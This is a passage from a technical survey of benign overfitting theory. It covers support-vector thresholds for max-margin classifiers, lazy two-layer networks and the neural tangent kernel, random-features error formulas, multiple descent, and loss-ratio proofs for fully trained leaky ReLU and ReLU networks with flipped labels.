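When the inputs are pure noise, m_i is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(n/d). The largest of n such nearly independent values is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero, so all of them are below one when d is above 2n log n. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that this is the exact threshold for Gaussian inputs. As n grows, the probability that every example is a support vector tends to one above 2n log n and to zero below it, with a transition zone no wider than order n√(log n). In their simulations, with 400 trials per setting, the transition occurred at the same place for six different coordinate distributions.

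For n = 1,000 the threshold is about 13,800 dimensions. Just below it, nearly every training example is still a support vector. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula from the physicists Buhot and Gordon for the fraction of support vectors when d and n grow in proportion. At d = 10n, it gives about 99.8%, so only about two examples in a thousand would have larger margins.

The weights differ even when every example is a support vector. They typically deviate from their mean by a fraction of about √(n/d), and the most extreme deviate by about √(2n log n/d). With n = 1,000, the smallest weight is near zero at the threshold where every example becomes a support vector. At d = 100,000, the weights lie between about 0.63 and 1.37 times the mean, and at d = 1,000,000 they are all within about 12% of it. The losses in Chatterji and Long's proof correspond to these weights, and the proof requires only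 that they be within a constant factor of one another. For pure noise inputs, the weights of the final solution satisfy this once d is a modest multiple of n log n, so d of order n² is far more than necessary.

The n² is necessary if someone can choose the labels after seeing the inputs. They could pick one example and label the others so that every inner product with it pushes its margin upwards. The total of these contributions would then exceed the example's own term unless d is above about 0.64n². Labels flipped at random, without regard to the noise vectors, can't be lined up in this way. Muthukumar and colleagues also have a theorem that covers all 2ⁿ labellings of the same inputs at once, which for isotropic inputs requires d to be at least a constant times n² log n.

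The older explanations of why max-margin classifiers predict well are also uninformative in this regime. One classical bound on the test error is the fraction of training examples that are support vectors, which is now 1. Another depends on the size of the margin, and Hsu and colleagues showed that this bound can't fall below 1/2 here.

### Sharper error bounds

When the max-margin classifier coincides with least squares, its error can be computed much more precisely. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) did this in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* for the standard model with Gaussian noise and randomly flipped labels. They proved that every example is a support vector if d is above a constant times each of n log n, n√(log n)·‖μ‖ and n‖μ‖². The error against noisy labels is then at most about η + exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/d), provided ‖μ‖ is above a constant. Their result removed the n² from the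 condition on d and added a factor of n to the exponent.

Chatterji and Long lose this factor in their bound on the length of w, where they bound the length of a sum of n vectors by the sum of their lengths, which is of order n√d. For nearly perpendicular vectors, the true length is about √(nd), shorter by a factor of √n. The exponent depends on the square of (μ·w)/‖w‖, so it changes by a factor of n. In the example with d = 100,000, using the true length raises the exponent from 0.4 to 40, ignoring constants.

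Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, obtained the bound

exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d))

for a wider class of noise distributions, assuming that d is at least a constant times n² and n√(log n)·‖μ‖. Their model has no flipped labels, so the only noise comes from the overlap between the two classes. They also proved matching lower bounds for Gaussian noise, up to constants. When d is far above n‖μ‖², the error is at least of order exp(−c′·n‖μ‖⁴/d). This doesn't go to zero once d passes n‖μ‖⁴, so the upper end of the range for the averaging classifier is also a real limit for the max-margin classifier.

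The lower end, n‖μ‖², is different. The averaging classifier needs it in order to fit flipped labels, but an interpolating classifier can give flipped examples more weight. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular, the minimum-norm interpolating solution would have weights proportional to

1 − (1 − 2η)r for correctly labelled examples and 1 + (1 − 2η)r for flipped ones, with r = n‖μ‖²/(d + n‖μ‖²).

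The two classifiers compare as follows for the example with n = 100, ten flipped labels and ‖μ‖² = 200, with errors measured against the true labels.

| Input dimension d | Average: margin of a flipped example | Average: error on new points | Interpolation: flipped weight ÷ correct weight | Interpolation: error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −14,000 | practically zero | 6.3 | about 5 in 10 million |
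| 100,000 | 84,000 | about 1 in a million | 1.3 | about 4 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 984,000 | 5.6% | 1.03 | 5.7% |
| 100,000,000 | about 10⁸ | 44% | 1.00 | 44% |

At d = 2,000, interpolation fits the ten flipped labels by giving them about six times the weight of the others, and it still makes very few test errors. The condition d ≥ C·n‖μ‖² in the theorems with flipped labels is therefore sufficient but not necessary for harmless memorisation by a linear classifier. Wang and Thrampoulidis's proof uses it to keep the weights of the correctly labelled examples positive. At d = 2,000 these weights are about a quarter of what they would be without the signal, and the random inner products between inputs are large enough to turn a few of them negative. The max-margin solution would leave those examples out, so it would not exactly match the least-squares solution.

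Memorising the flipped labels never helps in this example. Wang and Thrampoulidis found the same when the noise has similar variance in all directions. Adding a ridge penalty lowers their bound on the error, which is lowest as the penalty goes to infinity and the classifier becomes the average. But interpolation can beat both the average and every ridge penalty if one direction has much larger variance than the rest and carries no signal. Interpolation keeps the weight on that direction small, while the average includes all of its noise.

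Uneven noise variances also reduce how strong the signal must be. Cao and colleagues considered noise whose variance along the k-th principal direction is k^−α, with n held constant. For α = 0, the isotropic case, ‖μ‖ has to grow faster than d^(1/4) for the error to approach zero. For α between 1/2 and 1, ‖μ‖ only has to grow without limit, however slowly, because the many weak directions add little interference on new points.

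Muthukumar and colleagues compared classification with regression, using Gaussian inputs with a few strong directions and many weak ones. In the simplest case, one strong direction has variance λ, the others have variance close to one, and the sign of the input's component in the strong direction determines the label. Minimum-norm regression recovers the signal only if λ is well above d/n, whereas the classifier's error vanishes if λ is well above √(d/n). With n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, these thresholds are about 1,000 and 32. In terms of d, the condition for regression is that d is well below nλ, and for classification that d is well below nλ². If λ is replaced by ‖μ‖², the dimensions between these two limits are those where the averaging classifier memorises flipped labels and still predicts well.

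## 2019 to 2022: two-layer networks that stay near their initialisation

A two-layer network is not linear in its first-layer weights, so the formulas for linear models don't apply to it directly. From 2019, theorists worked around this by studying very wide networks, which can fit every training label with only tiny changes to each weight. For changes this small, the network's output is almost linear in the weight changes, and training becomes a form of linear regression.

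### Linearising the network

Let w_j be the random starting weights of neuron j and Δ_j the change that training makes to them. If the changes are small, the output is approximately

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ_j a_j φ′(w_j·x) (Δ_j·x),

where f_0 is the network's output at the start. This is a linear model with md coefficients, the entries of the Δ_j. Its features are the entries of the vectors a_j φ′(w_j·x) x, which stay fixed during training. Training in which this approximation holds is called lazy. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, explain that gradient descent on the squared error then finds the solution closest to the starting weights, just as least squares started from zero finds the shortest interpolating vector.

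That solution depends on the inputs only through the inner products of their feature vectors,

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) · (1/m) Σ_j φ′(w_j·x) φ′(w_j·x′).

A function of this type is called a kernel, and this one is the neural tangent kernel. As m grows, the average over neurons approaches its expected value. For ReLU, that value is the probability that a neuron with random weights is active on both inputs, which is 1/2 − θ/(2π) when the angle between the inputs is θ.

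The weights need to move only a little to fit the labels. Suppose the inputs have length √d, the initial weight vectors have length one, the labels are ±1 and the output starts at zero. If n is well below d² and the network is wide enough, the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix of kernel values is about d/4 for ReLU. The smallest weight change that fits all the labels then has squared length at most 4n/d, so the root-mean-square change per neuron, over m neurons, is at most 2√(n/(md)). With d = 100, n = 1,000 and m = 100,000, this is at most 2% of a weight vector's initial length.

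Small weight changes don't guarantee that the trained network agrees with the linear model on new inputs. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2020) give a theorem on this agreement for networks trained on the squared error with a smooth φ, which excludes ReLU. At the usual output scale, the theorem requires md to be well above both n² and n⁵/d⁴. In the example, n⁵/d⁴ is 10⁷, so even 100,000 neurons are not clearly enough. They expect this requirement to be an artefact of the proof. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant also makes it lazy, because smaller weight changes then suffice to fit the labels. In that case, md needs to exceed n only by logarithmic factors.

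In the random-features model, which Belkin and colleagues used to show double descent, only the output weights a_j are trained, so the model is exactly linear in the m features φ(w_j·x).

### More neurons or more dimensions

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, computed the test error of this model in the limit where d, n and m all grow in proportion. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d. In the simplest case the labels are β·x plus noise of variance σ², where β has length r. They include a ridge penalty and let it shrink to zero only after d has gone to infinity, so their result strictly covers models that almost interpolate. They conjecture that exact interpolation gives the same error.

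The excess risk diverges at m = n and falls steadily as m grows beyond it. For m > n, the part due to label noise simplifies to

σ²n/(m − n) + σ²V(n/d), with V(ρ) = ½[(1 + c + ρ)/√((ρ − 1 + c)² + 4c) − 1].

The first term is the least-squares formula for noise damage, with the number of features m in place of the input dimension. The second term doesn't depend on m. The constant c, which depends only on φ and is 0.363 for ReLU, acts as a ridge penalty that comes from the random features themselves. With c = 0 and d > n, the second term would be σ²n/(d − n), the noise damage in linear regression.

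The error from lost signal also diverges at m = n, even when the labels contain no noise. With n = 2d, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the excess risk is about 22 at m = 1.1n, 2.9 at m = 2n and 1.0 at m = 10n, and it levels off at 0.80 as m grows further, compared with 5 for predicting zero. Widening the model therefore removes nearly all of the excess risk caused by the peak, even with d/n fixed at one half.

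Changing d/n has a different effect. The next table gives the excess risk in the limit of large m, with the same r² and σ². The last column is for a lazy ReLU network with a trained first layer. Montanari and Zhong showed that its error follows the same formulas with c = 1.

| d/n | Least squares on the raw inputs | Wide random features | Wide lazy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
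| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| 1 | diverges | 1.88 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 4.66 |

At d = n/10, random features match ordinary least squares, although they reproduce every noisy label and least squares doesn't. At d = 10n, all three models are only slightly better than predicting zero. The noise part for random features peaks at about 0.47σ² near d = 0.73n and fades on both sides, but the lost signal keeps growing as d/n increases. In this regression problem, then, overfitting becomes benign when m is far above n and d is far below n, but not when d is large relative to n.

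If the target is not linear, the model recovers only its linear part when d, n and m are proportional. The nonlinear part stays in the error and also acts like additional label noise. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, Mei and Montanari replaced the label noise with a quadratic term of the same variance, and the test error barely changed.

### The built-in penalty

The ReLU kernel of the lazy network shows where the built-in penalty comes from. Let t be the cosine of the angle between two inputs of length √d. Dividing the kernel by d and expanding in powers of t gives

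t/4 + (t² + t⁴/6 + …)/(2π).

When an input is paired with itself, t = 1, and the linear term and the higher-order terms contribute 1/4 each. For two different random inputs, t is about 1/√d, so the linear term is about 1/(4√d) and the higher-order terms total only about 1/(2πd). If n is well below d², the higher-order terms therefore add little to the kernel matrix except 1/4 on each diagonal entry and a nearly constant offset that behaves like an intercept. Apart from the offset, the matrix is approximately a quarter of the one for linear regression plus a quarter of the identity.

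Adding a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix is what ridge regression does. Interpolating with the full kernel therefore gives almost the same predictions on new inputs as ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of d on the squared length of the weights. When n is well above d, this penalty multiplies each coefficient by about n/(n + d). In general the penalty is cd, where c is the ratio of the higher-degree part of the kernel to its linear part, here (1/4)/(1/4) = 1. For random features c is smaller, because more of the ReLU function itself is linear.

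The network fits the noisy labels exactly, but ridge regression doesn't. The network's function is approximately the ridge regression fit plus a narrow spike centred on each training input. The spike at x_i is as high as the residual that ridge regression leaves on example i. At another input, the spike shrinks to about (2/π)t² of that height, which is less than 1% for d = 100 and a typical t of 0.1.

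With n = 1,000, and allowing for the intercept, the remains of the spikes at a new point typically add up to about 28% of the size of one spike. In squared error, that is about 8% of the mean squared residual. The spikes fit the label noise almost entirely in places where new inputs don't fall, so they memorise it with little interference, even though d is only a tenth of n.

The squared cosines matter because they are also inner products. If each input x is replaced by the list of all products of pairs of its coordinates, the inner product of two lists is (x·x′)². Each list has about d²/2 distinct entries, so n lists can be nearly perpendicular as a group when d² is far above n, even if the inputs are not. This is possible with d = 100 and n = 1,000, for example, although 1,000 inputs are too many to be nearly perpendicular as a group in 100 dimensions.

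Montanari and Zhong proved a general version of this result. It applies when n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for some integer ℓ, away from the ends of the range, and md exceeds n by a factor of some power of log(md). The interpolating lazy model then has nearly the same test error as ridge regression on polynomials of degree ℓ in the inputs, with a penalty determined by the higher-degree part of the kernel. Finite width changes the test error by an amount of order √(n/(md)), up to logarithms. The target only needs to have finite variance, but the model recovers none of its components above degree ℓ.

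Under the same condition on md, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays away from zero, so the model can fit any labels. The condition is close to the best possible, since Montanari and Zhong also showed that a two-layer network with weights of polynomial size can't fit even a little more than half of n random labels with a reasonable margin unless md log d is at least of order n. In their simulations with d = 20, the training error dropped to zero as md passed n, while the test error peaked there and then fell to the value for the infinitely wide kernel. For random features, the peak is at m = n. Training the first layer moves it to md = n, because there are d times as many coefficients to fit.

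They also tested the equivalence with linear ridge regression, using 4,000 examples in 500 dimensions and between 10 and 1,000 neurons. The lazy model's errors closely matched those of ridge regression with the predicted penalty.

The penalty built into the kernel can be larger than the optimal one. In isotropic linear regression, the optimal penalty is dσ²/r², so a well-chosen penalty always helps. ReLU random features already supply a penalty of 0.363d, so adding a ridge penalty helps only if r²/σ² is below about 2.75. Mei and Montanari found such a threshold for every φ they considered. Above it, the best predictor in the wide limit has no added penalty.

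The spikes are harmless only for new inputs unrelated to the training set. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, studied inputs with two independent parts, only one of which determines the label, such as an object and an irrelevant background. They queried the trained model with a training example's background and a different object. The output still correlated with the original label, because the query was close enough to the training input to pick up part of its spike. For random features and the neural tangent kernel, they bounded this correlation by a constant times the square root of the test error. A model that predicts well therefore reveals less about its training labels, because it had less of each label left to memorise.

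### Several descents

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, studied kernels that depend on the inner product of the inputs, with d = n^α and α between 0 and 1. Let ℓ be the whole number for which α lies between 1/(ℓ+1) and 1/ℓ. They bounded the excess risk of the interpolating solution by a constant times

d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1),

which is of order n^(−β) with

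β = min{(ℓ+1)α − 1, 1 − ℓα}.

The two terms match the two parts of the noise error in benign linear regression, k*/n and n/R_{k*}. The strong directions are the polynomials of degree up to ℓ. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! of them, and the model has to estimate each one from noisy data. The products of degree ℓ+1 are the weak directions that absorb the remaining noise, and there must be far more than n of them.

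The exponent β is zero at α = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, where d is a whole-number root of n, and it approaches zero as α approaches 1. When β is zero, the bound doesn't shrink as n grows. At these roots, the number of products of some degree is comparable to n, which is too many for the model to estimate and too few for it to fit the noise harmlessly. Between them, the bound has valleys at d = n^(2/3), n^(2/5), n^(2/7) and so on, where the risk is at most of order n^(−1/3), n^(−1/5) and n^(−1/7).

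For n = 1,000, the sum of the two terms is about 0.2 at d = 100, rises to about 1 near d = 32, and falls to about 0.5 near d = 16. With d fixed, more data can make the model worse whenever n approaches d, d² or d³. The valleys become shallower as α falls, and there is no guarantee in fixed dimension, where the Laplace kernel is known not to be consistent.

This is only an upper bound, and Liang and colleagues left a matching lower bound as an open problem. They did compute the noise error for n = 5,000 and a range of d, and found peaks at the predicted locations. Montanari and Zhong's theorem also does not cover n close to d², d³ or higher powers of d.

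The bound also holds for the neural tangent kernel, with an extra factor of log d in the second term, and therefore for sufficiently wide trained networks. However, the target must be an average of kernel functions with weights that stay bounded as d grows, which limits its variation around a constant to about 1/d. This excludes a linear function with r² = 1, so the result is informative mainly about noise, and Montanari and Zhong's theorem is more informative about learning a signal.

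### Noise in the inputs

Li, Zhou and Gretton (2021), in *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks*, asked whether noise in the inputs could have the same effect as the weak directions. Their model is a ReLU network with a frozen first layer and m > n > d. The input's variance along its i-th principal direction decays like i^(−γ) with γ > 1, and each coordinate also receives independent noise of variance d^(−ζ), with 1 ≤ ζ < γ. This noise gives every direction some variance, as in Bartlett and colleagues' finite-dimensional examples.

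They bounded the error from label noise above and below by constant multiples of σ²m/(nd). The rest of the error is at most of order √((log m)/n) + d^(2−ζ/2)/n. For d = √n, ζ = 2 and m proportional to n, the total error is of order √((log n)/n), close to the best rate any method could guarantee. If m is instead n^1.25, the total is of order n^(−1/4). They concluded that the model starts to get worse again once m passes nd, and so by n² at the latest.

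These bounds are hard to reconcile with Mei and Montanari's formula, in which the noise damage is σ² at m = 2n, however large d is, and falls as m increases. Part of the gap could come from the different inputs. But the lower bound can't hold for every m, because with n and d fixed, random-features interpolation converges to interpolation with a fixed kernel as m grows. Its error converges too, so the rise beyond nd neurons can't continue indefinitely. The near-optimal rate with m proportional to n also needs independent confirmation. Li and colleagues noted that their analysis doesn't cover d > n or training of the first layer.

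### What a fixed kernel leaves out

In all of these results, the random initialisation fixes the features, and the data affect only the coefficients. This limitation is clearest when the label depends on a single direction, y = g(β·x) with β unknown. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the kernel treats all directions alike, so it has to estimate polynomials in all d coordinates to learn a function of one combination of them. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved that with between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, such kernel methods fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ, even with unlimited width. With unlimited data and width m between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), random features fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ, and the lazy network fits at most one of degree ℓ+1.

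In one of Montanari and Zhong's simulations, a degree-four function of the input along one direction, β, accounted for a fifth of the target's variance. With d = 20, the lazy model would need more than d⁴ = 160,000 examples to recover that part, although the unknown β has only 20 coordinates. A network that turned its weights towards β could in principle use far fewer. Misiakiewicz and Montanari end their lectures by giving this failure as the reason to study networks whose weights move.

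Feature learning might leave the account of noise largely intact. Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, start from a general formula for the risk of minimum-norm regression that also governs kernels and random features. Let λ_i be the variances of the features along their principal directions, and choose κ so that Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n. The noise then adds σ²v/(1 − v), where

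v = (1/n) Σ_i (λ_i/(λ_i + κ))².

Overfitting noise is benign if v tends to zero and catastrophic if v tends to one. They proved that a rank-k change to the covariance matrix, however large, moves v by at most 3k/n. In their experiments, one step of training the first layer changed the largest eigenvalue of the hidden features' covariance more than a hundredfold, while v moved by less than 0.04. A few learned directions thus leave most of the weak directions available to absorb noise. Their calculation applies to least squares on the updated features, not to a network that keeps training its first layer until it fits the noisy labels.

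The lazy-training theorems here are for the squared error, where training stops once the network fits the labels. Under the logistic loss the weights keep growing, so a network of fixed width eventually moves too far from its random initialisation for the linear approximation to hold.

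## 2022 to 2023: the first results for fully trained networks

By 2021, theorists working outside the lazy regime could show that gradient descent fits a two-layer network's training labels, or that the network predicts well despite wrong labels, but not both at once. Brutzkus and colleagues proved in 2018 that stochastic gradient descent trains a leaky ReLU network to zero loss when the data are linearly separable and no label is wrong. Frei, Cao and Gu allowed wrong labels in 2021 and bounded the test error by a constant times √η, but their argument did not cover networks that go on to fit those labels. In 2022, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett proved that a network can fit the wrong labels and still predict well, even when its weights move far from their random initial values.

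### The theorem and its assumptions

The data follow the standard model, x = ỹμ + z, with a fraction η of the labels flipped. The network has any width m, including m = 1. Its activation is a leaky ReLU with the kink rounded off, so that the slope φ′ always lies between γ and 1 and changes at a rate of at most H. Full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the first layer. For a large enough constant C and a failure probability δ, the theorem assumes

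- d ≥ C·max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)),
- ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) and n ≥ C log(1/δ),
- η ≤ 1/C,
- a step size α ≤ 1/(C d² max(1, H/√m)),
- an initialisation scale ω with ω√(md) ≤ α.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, training for long enough then brings the loss below any chosen level, so that the network reproduces every label, and the error against noisy test labels is at most

η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The second term alone bounds the clean test error. Overfitting is therefore benign when the assumptions hold and n‖μ‖⁴/d grows without limit.

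The condition on d is the same as Chatterji and Long's. For it to hold and the error bound to be small, ‖μ‖² must be well above √(d/n) and well below d/n. The averaging classifier memorises flipped labels harmlessly in the same range. If ‖μ‖² = √d, for example, the assumption d ≥ C·n‖μ‖² becomes d ≥ C²n², and the exponent in the error bound is n/C.

The lower limit on ‖μ‖² ensures that every training input lies on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, so only the flipped labels disagree with the boundary. The noise vector's component along μ has standard deviation one, so over n examples μ·z_i reaches at most about ‖μ‖√(2 log n), which is less than half of ‖μ‖². The lower limit on n keeps the number of flipped labels in the sample close to ηn.

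The assumption η ≤ 1/C allows a constant fraction of wrong labels, but the constant is tiny. With γ = 1/2, the proof requires η to be below about 1 in 100,000, so a training set of a thousand examples would contain no flipped labels. The bound is this small because of a loose factor in the proof. The linear classifiers in the previous sections easily tolerated 10% flipped labels.

The network can have any width because d exceeds n, so even a single neuron has more trainable weights than there are examples. With m = 1 the network is a linear classifier, since φ preserves the sign of w·x. The theorem therefore includes a version of Chatterji and Long's theorem with a better exponent. That exponent is the best possible up to constants, since a lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen for Gaussian noise shows that no method can achieve a clean test error below about exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/d) in this range of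 d.

### A tiny start and a large first step

The last two assumptions are very restrictive. If n = 1,000, m = 1,000, ‖μ‖² = 1,000, d = 10 million and C = H = 1, the exponent n‖μ‖⁴/d is 100. The step size must then be at most 10⁻¹⁴, and the starting weights must have standard deviation at most 10⁻¹⁹. Practitioners usually start with weights of order 1/√d, which here is about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

Such small weights make the network's starting output almost exactly zero on every input. The factor g_i, which sets the influence of example i on the next update, is then 1/2 for all examples, whether their labels are right or wrong. The first step adds to each weight vector

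(α/2n) a_j Σ_i φ′(w_j·x_i) y_i x_i.

Apart from the slopes φ′, this is the averaging classifier. In the example, each input's own term is about 10 million and the signal from the other examples is about 1 million, so the step fits both the flipped and the correct labels. Frei and colleagues prove that every margin is positive after one step. The margins are about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and the remaining steps only enlarge them. The bound on the number of steps needed to bring the loss below 1/(2n) is of order 3 × 10¹⁷.

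The first step is small in absolute terms but large relative to the starting weights. The starting weight matrix has length ω√(md), which is at most α, and the first update has length of about 0.4α√(d/n) for γ = 1/2. In the example, this step moves the weights by about 40 times their starting length, whereas all of training moved them by at most 2% in the previous section's lazy example. Frei and colleagues prove a weaker general version, in which the ratio of the first step's length to that of the starting weights is at least a constant times γ‖μ‖.

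The proof does not use the near-orthogonality of the starting weights to the data. Near-orthogonality makes the starting output small relative to the lengths involved, typically about ω√d, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the example. The proof instead bounds the output by ‖W‖₂‖x‖, where ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which the starting weight matrix can stretch any vector. This bound holds even for an input aligned with the weights as closely as possible. In the example it is about 10⁻¹², which is still negligible next to one, so the small size of the weights is enough for all examples to start with equal influence, whatever the angle between the weights and the data.

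The first update changes each margin by an amount of order αd/n, which must exceed the starting output. With the norm bound, this step requires d to be well above n²/m. Using near-orthogonality instead would relax that to d well above n/√m, but the theorem would not change, because a later step needs the n² condition on d anyway.

The first step also ends the near-orthogonality between weight vectors and training inputs. In the example, the cosine between them rises from about 0.0003 to about 1/√n, or 0.03. The theorem also has no lower limit on ω, so for the smoothed leaky ReLU the random initial weights could shrink towards zero without affecting the result.

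Later work on convolutional networks, covered in the next section, shows that the limits on starting weights and step size can be much looser. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) allows starting weights of order √n/d, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the example, and a step size of order d^(−3/2).

### The loss-ratio bound, where n² enters

After the first step the examples no longer have equal influence, and the flipped ones could come to dominate the updates. Frei and colleagues rule this out by showing that no g_i is ever more than a constant factor larger than any other, as Chatterji and Long did for linear classifiers. The difficulty was extending the argument to a network whose slopes change as it trains.

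In each step, the effect of example i on the margin of example k is proportional to g_i, to x_i·x_k and to the slope factor (1/m) Σ_j φ′(w_j·x_i) φ′(w_j·x_k). This factor varies during training but stays between γ² and 1, wherever the weights have gone. Let C₁ be a constant such that every squared length ‖x_i‖² lies between d/C₁ and C₁d. An example's own term is then always at least γ²d/C₁ times g_k, and each cross term is at most

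C₁(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ)))

times g_i. The lazy regime keeps the network's kernel fixed. Here the kernel moves, but its diagonal stays large and its other entries stay small.

Now compare two examples, 1 and 2, through the ratio R = exp(−y₁f(x₁))/exp(−y₂f(x₂)). Write ḡ for the average of all the g_i. One step changes log R by at most

−(α/n)(g₁γ²d/C₁ − g₂C₁d) + 2C₁αḡ(‖μ‖² + 2√(d log(n/δ))).

The first part comes from the two examples' own terms. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the cross terms, plus a small correction for the curvature of φ.

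Suppose that g₁ has grown to more than 2C₁²/γ² times g₂. The first part is then at most −αC₁d·g₂/n. By the induction hypothesis, all the g_i have so far stayed within a factor of 16C₁²/γ² of each other, so ḡ is at most that factor times g₂. The ratio R can't increase if

d ≥ (32C₁²/γ²) · n · (‖μ‖² + 2√(d log(n/δ))).

This is Chatterji and Long's inequality with a constant that depends on γ, and it gives the terms n‖μ‖² and n² log(n/δ) in the same way.

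If g₁ is not that much larger than g₂, the ratio may rise, but one step is too small to push it past the limit. At the start, R is at most e² because all outputs are below one in absolute value. By induction, the ratio then stays within the limit throughout training.

The constants are impractically large. The proof takes C₁ to be at least 4, and with γ = 1/2 the condition becomes d ≥ 67 million · n² log(n/δ). For a thousand examples, that is more than 4 × 10¹⁴ dimensions.

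Because the same bound makes the g_i comparable, every example's own term outweighs its cross terms. Every training margin therefore rises at every step, and a label that the network has fitted stays fitted. The bound also limits the flipped examples' share of the total gradient to at most a constant times η, which is why η has to be small.

*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) still uses this technique, bounding the ratio of two examples' loss gradients by induction over the training steps.

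### From balanced losses to test error

Because the g_i are balanced, the correctly labelled examples outweigh the flipped ones along μ. Each step raises the network's average margin on new points, measured against their true labels, by at least αγ²‖μ‖²ḡ/8, while the length of the weight matrix grows by at most a constant times α√(d/n)·ḡ. This sharper bound on the length recovers the factor of n missing from Chatterji and Long's exponent.

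The average margin on a new point, divided by the length of the weights, is therefore at least of order ‖μ‖²√(n/d), which is about 10 in the example. The network's output changes by at most the length of the weights per unit change in the input. For the noise distributions in the theorem, such a function rarely differs from its mean by more than a few times that length. Squaring the ratio gives the exponent n‖μ‖⁴/d.

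The argument for the training loss also uses the signal. Moving each w_j in the direction a_jμ always lowers the loss at a rate of at least γ‖μ‖ḡ/4, because most examples agree with μ and no example that disagrees has a disproportionate influence. Gradient descent can therefore stall only if ḡ is close to zero, which means that the network fits every label well.

### ReLU neurons that stay active

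The theorem relies on the slope bound γ > 0, which ordinary ReLU does not satisfy. A ReLU neuron has slope zero on every input with w_j·x < 0, so an example that activates no neuron has no own term and contributes nothing to the weight updates. Xu and Gu (2023), in *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*, extended the theorem to ReLU and similar activations without smoothing the kink. They also dropped the assumption that the noise coordinates are independent.

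Their dimension condition is the same up to constants, d ≥ C(n‖μ‖² + n² log(n/δ)), and so are the limits on α and ω. They add the requirements m ≥ C log(n/δ), n ≥ C log(m/δ) and

‖μ‖² ≥ C√((d/n) log(md/(nδ))).

The clean test error is then at most exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)). The condition on ‖μ‖ is a mild restriction, since by Giraud and Verzelen's lower bound no classifier predicts well when ‖μ‖² is far below √(d/n).

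The random initialisation matters more for ReLU. Its scale can still be arbitrarily small, but its direction determines which neurons respond to which examples. The inner product w_j·x_i has a signal part of size about ω‖μ‖ and a noise part of size about ω√d. The noise part dominates in high dimension, so each example initially activates a given neuron with probability about one half, regardless of its class. For each example, about a quarter of the neurons are active and have an output weight a_j with the same sign as the observed label. The proof requires only that some constant fraction of neurons meet both conditions.

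Xu and Gu show that these matched pairs of neuron and example stay active throughout training. When neuron j is active on x_i and a_j agrees with y_i, the example's own contribution to w_j·x_i is positive and of order g_i d. The other n − 1 contributions total at most a constant times nḡ(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ))), so the condition on d makes w_j·x_i grow. The n² in that condition is therefore needed a second time, here for each neuron. In the induction, a bounded loss ratio keeps matched pairs active, active pairs make every margin grow in proportion to g_i d/n, and that growth keeps the ratio bounded at the next step.

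Following each example separately also gives a smaller bound on the number of training steps. At each step, the loss of example i falls by about αd/n times the square of that loss, so after t steps it is at most of order n/(αdt). The number of steps needed to reach loss ε is then proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². In the running example, the theorem's bound is about 10¹⁴ steps, compared with 3 × 10¹⁷.

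On new points, the cross terms do cancel. Xu and Gu add up all the noise that the weights have accumulated. Relative to the accumulated signal, this sum has length of order √(d/n), and because the new noise vector z is independent of it, their inner product is no larger than that, up to logarithms. So ‖μ‖⁴ only needs to be well above d/n. A per-step argument would need ‖μ‖⁴ to be well above d, because it has to allow for the largest inner product between z and any training noise vector, about √(d log n). Xu and Gu's approach doesn't work for a training example, because the example's own noise vector has shaped the weights, which is why the same proof can be sharp for test error and still need d ≥ n² to fit the labels.

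The bound implies that, on a typical new point, every neuron whose output weight matches the true class is active and the rest output zero. Away from the training set, the ReLU network's neurons therefore fall into two groups, one for each class.

Xu and Gu's theorem holds for any choice of up to ηn flipped training labels, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing all the inputs. As with linear classifiers, such an adversary makes part of the n² requirement on d necessary, even when only a tenth of the labels can be flipped. For a linear classifier and pure-noise inputs, those flips can outweigh an example's own term whenever d is below about 0.12n². For randomly flipped labels, the n² requirement may be only a limitation of the proof.

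### Three outcomes with the hinge loss

All of these arguments rely on a loss that never reaches zero. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), reaches zero once an example's margin is at least one, and the example then stops contributing to updates. The loss-ratio bound fails as soon as one example's loss is zero and another's is still positive, because the ratio is then infinite.

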